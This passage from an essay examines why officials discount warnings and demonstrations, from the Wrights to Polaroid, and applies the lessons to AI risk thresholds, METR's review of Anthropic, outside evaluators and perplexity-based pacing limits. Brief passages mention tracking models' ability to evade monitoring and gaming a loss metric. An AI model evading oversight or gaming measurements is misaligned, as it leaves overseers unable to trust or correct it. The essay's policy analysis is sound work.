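Langley's failure in 1903 and OpenAI's withdrawn claim about the Erdős problems were false alarms of this kind, and people cited both against the next claimant. The weather studies are an imperfect guide to such cases because a weather service issues hundreds of warnings, from which residents can learn how often it is right, whereas Langley and the Wrights were different people with different machines. The evidence also does not justify ignoring everyone in a field because of one embarrassing error.

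### Discounting what a seller says

Kesselheim and colleagues measured distrust of sellers in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent American doctors summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. The trials varied in quality, and each summary named either a drug company or the government's National Institutes of Health as the funder, or named no funder. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the National Institutes of Health. The difference was similar for good trials and bad ones.

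Companies sometimes hide unwelcome results or present them misleadingly, so the doctors had reason to be wary. But a well-designed trial makes this harder, so their distrust should have shrunk as trial quality rose. If it did not, they were probably using the funder's name as a rule of thumb. That rule is easy to apply and roughly right on average, but it is unfair to a company that has run a careful trial.

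Other people discount too little. In *Are Small Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined trades made after stockbrokers' analysts published recommendations, which tend to be too favourable. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", ignored a plain "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the words literally and bought after both kinds of "buy". The large traders had learned how the analysts exaggerated and corrected for it, which is better than believing the analysts or ignoring them.

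Corner and colleagues show that a source's reliability limits how strong its report can be as evidence. Many people therefore reasonably withheld judgment on Claude Mythos until the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it.

Distrust of sellers does not fit the case of the car hackers, who were academics with nothing to sell to General Motors, and GM seems to have believed them. The Army declined the Wrights' offer even though they would take payment only after a successful flight, which should have eased any distrust.

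### People who believed and did not act

All four explanations concern what people believe, so they cannot explain the behavior of decision makers who were already convinced. GM seems to have believed the researchers in 2010 but still took almost five years to repair its cars. The White House kept changing its policy on Mythos in 2026, although even its best-known critic of Anthropic accepted that the threat was real.

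Psychological research on appeals to fear, quoted in *The well-meaning but useless or counterproductive social science establishment* (2025), a blog post, suggests that frightening people changes their behaviour if they feel able to deal with the threat and makes them defensive if they feel helpless. The post questions the finding's practical use and some of the research behind it. Even if the finding is right, it is about how capable people feel, whereas GM actually lacked a working repair.

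Pride and fear of embarrassment clearly mattered too. General Crozier would not send an officer to Dayton, and German officials worried about looking foolish if they signed a contract. But how much an official has to fear from a mistake depends largely on how superiors, newspapers and legislators treat it.

We can judge how much a bias mattered by imagining an unbiased person in the same job. An unbiased chief of the Bureau of Ordnance would probably have repeated the gunnery test at sea. But even an unbiased French war minister might well have let the option on the Wrights' aeroplane lapse in April 1906, because the danger of war was passing and the price was still a million francs.

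## Institutional explanations of discounting

Even an unbiased official has to work within an office's staff, rules and budget, and may lose the job over a mistake. Organisational researchers have described several ways these conditions lead sensible people to reject a working technology. Much of their evidence comes from histories of single companies or wars, which are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how often it operates.

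### Standard replies

An office that receives many worthless proposals can save time by treating them all alike. A junior officer skims each letter for something familiar, such as a request for money, and sends the standard reply. Nobody examines the evidence, so its quality doesn't affect the reply.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how the number and arrangement of reviewers affect mistakes. They compared organisations in which two reviewers must both approve a project with those in which either can approve it alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 devices, of which 100 are real, suppose each reviewer independently accepts 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones.

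| Arrangement | Real devices accepted | False devices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 990 |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 64 | 99 |
| Two reviewers, either may accept | 96 | 1,881 |

Requiring a second signature keeps out nine-tenths of the false devices but also 16 real ones. Carlson could offer his copier to more than 20 companies and needed only one to accept. Having many possible backers also helped Theranos, which needed to convince only some of the investors it met. The Wrights had only one possible buyer in the United States. Sims had only the Navy to persuade until he wrote to the President, who became a second reviewer.

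The American Board of Ordnance and Fortification clearly used a standard reply, since two of its presidents sent the Wrights the same irrelevant paragraph about financial assistance. The Navy's bureaus also filed Sims's first reports without acting on them. But the Bureau of Ordnance later ran an experiment, so routine handling cannot explain why it still disbelieved him.

Historians rarely have a record of everything an office turned away, but medical journals keep such records. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals. The journals rejected the 14 manuscripts that other researchers later cited most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers, although the manuscripts that editors rejected at once generally received fewer citations than those they sent out for review. Judged by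 citations, which measure attention rather than truth, the editors' quick decisions were good on average but bad at spotting the rare exceptional paper. An army looking for one working aeroplane among 41 proposals would have the same problem.

### Lack of in-house knowledge

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" in a 1990 article of that name. The term means a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm's staff already know. A firm with no chemists will probably underrate a discovery in chemistry and see no reason to hire a chemist. It will then probably understand the next discovery even less, and eventually it may be unable to catch up.

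Cohen and Levinthal tested one consequence of this argument on American manufacturers. If firms do research partly to understand other people's research, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to use. They found that firms' research spending responded more to opportunities from basic science than to those from applied science, whose findings are closer to a usable form. This supports the general idea, but it does not show that any firm rejected a sound invention out of ignorance.

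Ignorance clearly mattered in the Theranos case, where the firm investing for the DeVos family hired nobody who could examine the technology. General Motors understood the researchers' warning but did not know enough about its suppliers' software to repair its cars quickly.

In other cases the decision makers had the relevant expertise. The Bureau of Ordnance employed the Navy's gun experts, who still misread their own test, and IBM and Kodak had excellent laboratories. Checking whether a demonstration took place can also require less knowledge than judging whether the claim is technically plausible. Henry Weaver, who made cash carriers for shops, confirmed the Wrights' flights in a day by talking to their neighbours.

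### Customers and business models

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen explained how competent managers can reject a product that their own engineers have built. A new technology often starts out worse than the old one at what existing customers care about. The company asks those customers, who say they don't want it. Managers then compare a small, uncertain market with a large, familiar one and move the engineers to other work. By the time the technology is good enough for existing customers, newer companies have years of experience with it.

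Clayton Christensen's main evidence came from disk drives. By early 1985, engineers at Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. But makers of desktop computers wanted more storage, not a smaller drive, and Seagate shelved the project. A new company, Conner Peripherals, sold small drives to makers of portable computers, and Seagate did not start selling its own until 1988.

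The theory of disruptive innovation probably explains fewer cases than its popularity suggests. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, 2015) surveyed experts on 77 of the examples that Christensen and a co-author had used, and found that only seven met all four of the theory's main conditions.

Polaroid, the instant-camera company, is a clearer example of a business model hindering a new technology. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti studied the company through interviews and its records in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and made its profit on film. It set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging. By 1992 its engineers had a working digital camera prototype with a 1.9-megapixel sensor, which captured about four times as many pixels as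 most competitors' sensors.

Polaroid's senior managers accepted that the company's digital camera worked but objected that it used no film. They believed that customers would always want a print, and they preferred a digital camera that would print on Polaroid's instant film. One employee recalled them asking why they should accept a 38% margin when film earned 70%. More than 40 other companies were selling digital cameras by the time Polaroid released its filmless camera in 1996, and Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

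The managers' question about margins was a good one, but they gave the wrong answer if film customers were going to leave anyway. Suppose that every $100 of digital sales replaces $100 of film sales. Polaroid gives up $70 to earn $38, and loses $32. If the customer would otherwise have bought a rival's digital camera, though, Polaroid gains $38. Selling the camera pays when

38 > 70 × (1 − q),

where q is the chance that the customer would have left anyway. That happens once q is above about 46%. In 1992 a manager could reasonably have put q lower than that, at least for the next few years. Phones later replaced most digital cameras, so an earlier launch might not have saved the company.

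IBM's consultants made a similar mistake in 1959 when they evaluated the Xerox 914 as if offices would have to buy it outright. The business model explains the earlier rejections of Carlson less well, because he did not yet have a reliable machine to sell or lease.

### Threats to a service's identity and budget

Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) defines an organisation's "essence" as its dominant group's view of what its main work should be. In a navy built around battleships, the senior officers have usually risen by commanding them. They defend the money and missions that support battleships, and a technology that makes battleships less important threatens their careers. They may therefore ask its supporters for stronger evidence than they would ask of anyone else.

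This explanation only partly fits the dispute over gunnery. Continuous-aim firing suggested that the Bureau of Ordnance had designed poor equipment, and Morison thought it also disturbed officers' settled way of life. But it did not threaten the Navy's ships or its budget.

In 1921 the threat was much more direct, since Billy Mitchell wanted to transfer the Navy's aircraft to a separate air force. Yet the Joint Board's main conclusion was sound, and the Navy was already building a carrier. One explanation, from Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991), is that military services adopt a new way of fighting when senior officers create a career path for the junior officers who practise it. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's aviation bureau from 1921, did this for naval pilots, and from 1926 the law required that carriers have aviators as captains. Naval officers could therefore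 accept the aeroplane without supporting a separate air force.

### Unequal blame

Officials may also ignore a warning because a false alarm would cost them more than a missed one. Suppose that an official suffers an amount of blame F for acting on a false alarm, and an amount M for ignoring a true one. If the warning has a probability p of being true, acting is safer for the official when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

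p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed warning and a false alarm bring equal blame, the official will act only on warnings that are more likely true than false. In the earlier example, a precaution was worth taking at any probability above 10%, so this official would wrongly ignore every warning with a probability between 10% and 50%. If a missed warning brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm, the official's threshold falls to 10%, the right level. If it brings 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1% and the official will take many precautions that are not worth taking.

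Voters seem to encourage officials to underprepare for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

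Blame can also make officials more willing to issue warnings. In October 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for wrongly reassuring people before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. (An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later.) About three months after the convictions, authorities in Tuscany issued an alert after a tremor, and thousands of people spent the night outdoors waiting for an earthquake that did not come. The trial may not have caused the alert, but it had given officials a reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed earthquake.

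The German officials who feared that people would laugh at them for buying an aeroplane are the clearest example among the cases. American officers had similar reason to worry about ridicule after Langley's machine fell into the Potomac, though their letters do not mention it. At Walgreens, an executive feared that a rival would get the Theranos machine, which made believing in it seem safer than doubting it. General Motors faced little blame for moving slowly as long as nobody outside the company knew whose cars were at risk.

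### Warnings that arrive in time

Scholars of military intelligence have long asked why attacks that a government's own analysts expected still surprise its leaders. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in the famous failures seldom came from the people who collected the intelligence and more often came from the leaders who received it. He attributed the leaders' mistakes to ambiguous evidence, limited time, and their tendency to interpret evidence through what they already believed.

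Betts doubted that reform could do much about this. A service that warns more readily misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so leaders take its warnings less seriously. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised when Egypt seemed ready to attack, but no attack came. That October Israeli leaders again saw threatening movements, but ordered a full mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. An official devil's advocate may not help either, because colleagues can stop listening to someone whose job is to disagree.

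Because Betts worked mainly from failures, he could not show how often warnings succeed. A government that mobilises in time may deter the attack, which makes it hard for historians to tell whether the warning was right. His argument does explain why more information would not have helped at General Motors or the White House, where decision makers had accepted the essential facts.

In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), Christoph Meyer and colleagues examined the gap between warnings of violent conflict and responses to them. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because officials do not notice it, do not believe it, think other problems are more urgent or see nothing useful they can do. If a warning has an 80% chance of getting past each of these four obstacles, it will lead to action 41% of the time. A demonstration that removed all disbelief would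 raise this to only 51%.

Looking at each obstacle also helps show when the person giving the warning is partly at fault. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded UN troops in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant suspected a plan to exterminate Tutsi in the capital. The heading described the cable as a request to protect the informant. Headquarters refused to let Dallaire raid a weapons store, and the genocide began in April. A clearer heading might not have changed the decision, since the UN had just lost many soldiers in Somalia. The Wrights made a similar mistake when they wrote to the Board without mentioning their photographs or witnesses.

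### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists a revision of this threshold among the company's recent policy changes.

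In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It called the risk from automated research low. It was less confident of this than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic had expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated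 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's criticism of the wording is fair. Both 1.97 and 1.2 are below two, so the wording did not show readers how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR (2026) had found a related weakness in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. On that occasion too, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

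The threshold may also have been closer than Anthropic's sentence suggested because the company and its policy used different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. The policy, as Cotra quotes it, compares overall progress with the past. METR later estimated that the rate of progress had doubled by October and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone was making progress about 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also derive this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). AI's own contribution could therefore be less than twofold even when overall progress was fast enough to meet the policy's first condition.

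METR's estimate for October is uncertain and cannot establish what was true in July. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, but did not use the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it had stronger evidence, but disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

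Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

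Anthropic had better data than anyone, so lack of knowledge cannot explain its August wording, but self-interest might. Admitting that it had crossed the threshold could have brought new obligations and unwelcome attention shortly before it sold shares. But investors also like rapid progress, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. Honest uncertainty is at least as likely an explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues called the result "very unexpected". They had no threshold crossing to admit, though they also had much less information than Anthropic had in August.

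METR had its own reason for caution, because Anthropic could refuse it access in future, although it did not pay METR. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might lead to such a refusal. Anthropic had also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. An evaluator in this position may lose more by publishing a harsh judgement than a mild one, even if its staff are scrupulous.

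### The cases compared

In the table, "strong" means documents or participants' own accounts support an explanation. "Weak" means only that the explanation fits what happened, and a dash means nothing supports it. The first four columns after the case names cover psychological explanations, and the other five cover institutional ones.

| Case | Misweighing evidence | Straight-line forecasts | Motive | Distrust | Standard reply | Lack of knowledge | Business model | Identity or budget | Unequal blame |
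|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army Board and the Wrights | – | – | Weak | Strong | Strong | – | – | – | Weak |
| European ministries and the Wrights | Weak | – | – | Weak | – | – | – | – | Strong |
| Bureau of Ordnance and Sims | Weak | – | Strong | Weak | Weak | – | – | Strong | Weak |
| Joint Board and bombing, 1921 | – | – | Weak | – | – | – | – | Weak | – |
| Companies and the photocopier | – | – | – | – | – | – | Strong | – | – |
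| Theranos's investors (believed too much) | Weak | – | Strong | – | – | Strong | – | – | Weak |
| General Motors, 2010–15 | – | – | – | – | – | Strong | Weak | – | Weak |
| Ford and Toyota, 2013 | – | – | Weak | – | – | – | – | – | Weak |
| Polaroid | – | – | – | – | – | – | Strong | Weak | – |
| Critics of Claude Mythos | Weak | – | – | Strong | – | – | – | – | – |
| White House and Mythos | – | – | – | Weak | – | – | – | – | – |
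| Officials shown AI demonstrations | – | – | – | – | – | Weak | – | – | – |
| AI forecasters | Weak | Strong | – | Weak | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's August report | – | – | Weak | – | – | – | – | – | Weak |

No explanation has strong support in more than two of the 14 cases. Unequal blame appears most often, in seven cases, followed by motive and distrust with six each. But the support for unequal blame is weak in six of its seven cases, and weak support is easy to find because almost every decision maker has something to fear from a mistake. Business models appear in fewer cases but explain more in them, because the consultants' report on the 914 and the interviews at Polaroid record the reasoning directly.

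Several explanations fit the Bureau of Ordnance's behaviour. Its officers may have been protecting their own designs, defending their service's customs or trusting decades of experience with guns that missed. A historian could begin to distinguish these explanations by comparing the officers with gunnery experts who had no part in designing the equipment. If those experts were just as sceptical, experience would be the better explanation.

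The Board's refusal of the Wrights is also hard to assign to one cause. Langley's failure, fear of ridicule and a habit of sending standard replies would each have led to the same letter. The Board's earlier correspondence could rule out Langley's 1903 crash as the reason for the paragraph, if the Board was already sending inventors the same paragraph before then.

The table is least useful for explaining the decisions of the French ministry and the White House, because both had reasons that would have swayed a well-informed, unbiased person with nothing to fear from blame.

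## What the cases imply for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities

Knowing why people doubted a demonstration does not tell us what would have convinced them. In most of the cases something eventually did.

| Case | What ended the doubt | Did serious harm come first? |
|---|---|---|
| The Wrights' aeroplane | Public flights in France and at Fort Myer in 1908 | No |
| Continuous-aim firing | The President put Sims in charge of target practice, and scores rose | No |
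| Aircraft against battleships | Sinkings in 1940 and 1941 | Yes |
| The photocopier | Customers' use of leased machines from 1960 | No |
| Theranos (a false belief) | A newspaper investigation and regulators' findings | Yes, patients had received unreliable results |
| The hacked Jeep | A remote attack on a moving car | No |
| Claude Mythos's skill at exploiting flaws | Independent tests | No |
| AI in mathematics | Proofs that other people could check | No |

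Harm occurred before the doubt ended in only two of the eight cases, so a warning can work before a disaster. The Jeep case is the best example, because Fiat Chrysler agreed to the recall before anybody knew of a malicious attack. Most of the doubters changed their minds after evidence that the person making the claim could hardly have faked. But the table includes only cases in which the doubt ended, so it can't show how often warnings fail.

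Most of these technologies were also useful, and their inventors could prove that they worked by using them. Wilbur Wright, for example, could fly past a grandstand of sceptics. People who warn that an AI model could help to make a pathogen have to persuade decision makers with weaker evidence, because the most convincing proof would be the harm itself.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

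The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that no such evidence will bring agreement in time. His *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when they were with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

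Yudkowsky argues that each student feared looking foolish and saw only other students hiding the same worry. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is near, but none that people generally accept as a reason to act. Even the people working on an invention can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. After each success in AI, people also say that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer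 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence.

Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She accepted that fear of embarrassment can stop people from acting, but thought a fire alarm was the wrong model for a public argument that lasts years. People in a smoky room have a few minutes and hardly talk, whereas people who worry about AI can publish evidence and persuade colleagues, which makes it easier for others to speak up. Societies have also begun to act on slow dangers such as climate change without a single decisive event.

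The smoke experiment fits her view. Students who stayed put told the experimenters afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam, so the calm of the others may have changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do. Scientists have also acted without an alarm. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. Researchers largely complied, and the US government issued safety guidelines two years later.

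Yudkowsky was right that people would dispute every sign, as they did with Mythos, and researchers who saw the mathematical proofs of 2026 still disagree widely about what will follow. He was less right about embarrassment, since by the end of November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for limits on the pace or power of AI. A warning can also succeed without general agreement, as when Theodore Roosevelt gave Sims his chance while the Bureau of Ordnance still thought Sims was wrong.

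### Agreeing in advance what would count

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking any dishes, and the other named scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The question made them consider what they actually expected. Like the forecasts before Active Site's laboratory trial, their answers also made it hard to claim later that they had foreseen a surprising result.

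A capability threshold pairs a prediction with a promised response. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. A company's staff may likewise act faster if they have already decided what to do when a model reaches a given level.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress also covers expected acceleration, so the company could announce in November 2026 that it had met the threshold before the danger fully existed. It could not have done so if the threshold had relied on a test of current models.

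However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it had been met, and had revised it in the months before that decision. METR had already thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it. A company that sets its own threshold can find reasons to wait, and outsiders can hardly check a judgement about models that do not exist yet. It would help if an outside body made the decision, or at least published its own verdict on the same day.

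Small differences in wording can also change what a warning means. In Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the forecast reached 50% only at 121 years. The researchers asked about every occupation had first given dates for several individual ones, which may have made their final date later. Even so, a company and a regulator that agreed to act "when AI can do all human work" might have meant dates many decades apart.

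### Evaluators inside the companies

The Jeep case showed the value of independent evaluation, since NHTSA's own laboratory found that the first repair was inadequate. But an evaluator can only find what the access granted by the company allows. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, noted that the UK's AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to that model before its release, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. If a model refuses every dangerous question, testers may learn how well it refuses but not what it could do for a user who got around the refusals.

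Some evaluators now have much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

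The comparison with banks overstates METR's power. A bank examiner has a legal right to enter and works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything. Redactions can also remove the evidence most likely to persuade a sceptic, as happened with METR's October assessment. Readers then have to trust METR, much as CivAI's audiences had to trust biologists they could not question. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR earns nothing from the models. Evaluators can reduce the problem by saying whether the redacted material supports or weakens their conclusion.

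### Repeating the same test

One test shows what a model can do now, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts the trend. Repeating the test over time shows how fast models are improving. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

Most tests, though, stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Scores therefore level off even if models keep improving.

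In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that should last longer. Language models first learn to predict text, in pretraining, and then practise tasks and receive rewards for success, in reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well pretraining has worked, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight tokens.

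OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code and published the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

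Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI may also have failed to correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, but that change cannot explain a bend in 2026 because OpenAI made it with GPT-4o in 2024.

A more serious objection is that even an accurate score may be a poor measure of danger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A regulator who saw the trend line bend would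 know that models were improving faster, but not whether they could help somebody build a weapon.

### Letting officials use the system

Officials who try a system themselves need not rely on someone else's account of it. The first offices to lease a Xerox 914 learned within weeks how much they would use it, which years of surveys had failed to show. A trial is most informative if the official chooses the task, as Theranos's investors should have done. Tax officials will learn more from giving a model an old case whose outcome they know than from watching a campaigner's prepared example.

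But hands-on use can also reassure people too much. Yudkowsky noticed that leading researchers often cited their daily experience of AI's stupid mistakes as a reason to think AGI was far away. An official who tries a model for an afternoon sees how well it does the official's own work now. The worst dangers may be in virology or hacking, where few officials could judge the answers, or in models that nobody outside the company that made them can use. Having the official try the same task on last year's model and this year's would at least show the direction of change.

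### A response that people can afford

Fiat Chrysler could agree to a recall quickly because it had a repair ready, which General Motors had lacked. Anyone who warns about an AI model should therefore also say what the decision maker could do in response and what that would cost.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two limited measures on 30 November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Investors can see what such measures cost, and outsiders can ask whether the company has kept to them.

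A response that is easy to accept may be too small to help. The new waiting period is fourteen days, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Fourteen days may be enough to run tests already prepared, but hardly enough to investigate a surprising result. A company could point to the wait as proof of its caution even if nobody had learned anything from it.

### OpenAI's proposed limit and Jared Kaplan's objections

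Pachocki also proposed a much larger response, which combines advance agreement with a repeated test. AI developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal does not bind anyone until somebody fills these gaps.

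On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss figures. However, he saw three drawbacks in a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

Kaplan first objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph supports this objection, since it suggests that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of the progress made in that period.

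He also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any token that contains one. Because −log 0 is infinite, the model's perplexity is infinite, though it may be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

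A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of sets of practice tasks, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could catch up quickly once it ended. If a limit lasted a year and a company then caught up in three months, safety researchers would gain up to a year at first, but after fifteen months AI would be as capable as it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because amending a flawed standard is easier than creating a new one.

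Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but they take more judgement to measure, so companies could argue over them for longer. The objections are good reasons to use other measures alongside perplexity, but they don't justify keeping it secret, and both companies have now published it.

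### How much evidence regulators should wait for

Companies can slow down voluntarily, but a government that wants to force them to has to justify a law. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should in turn produce more evidence. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

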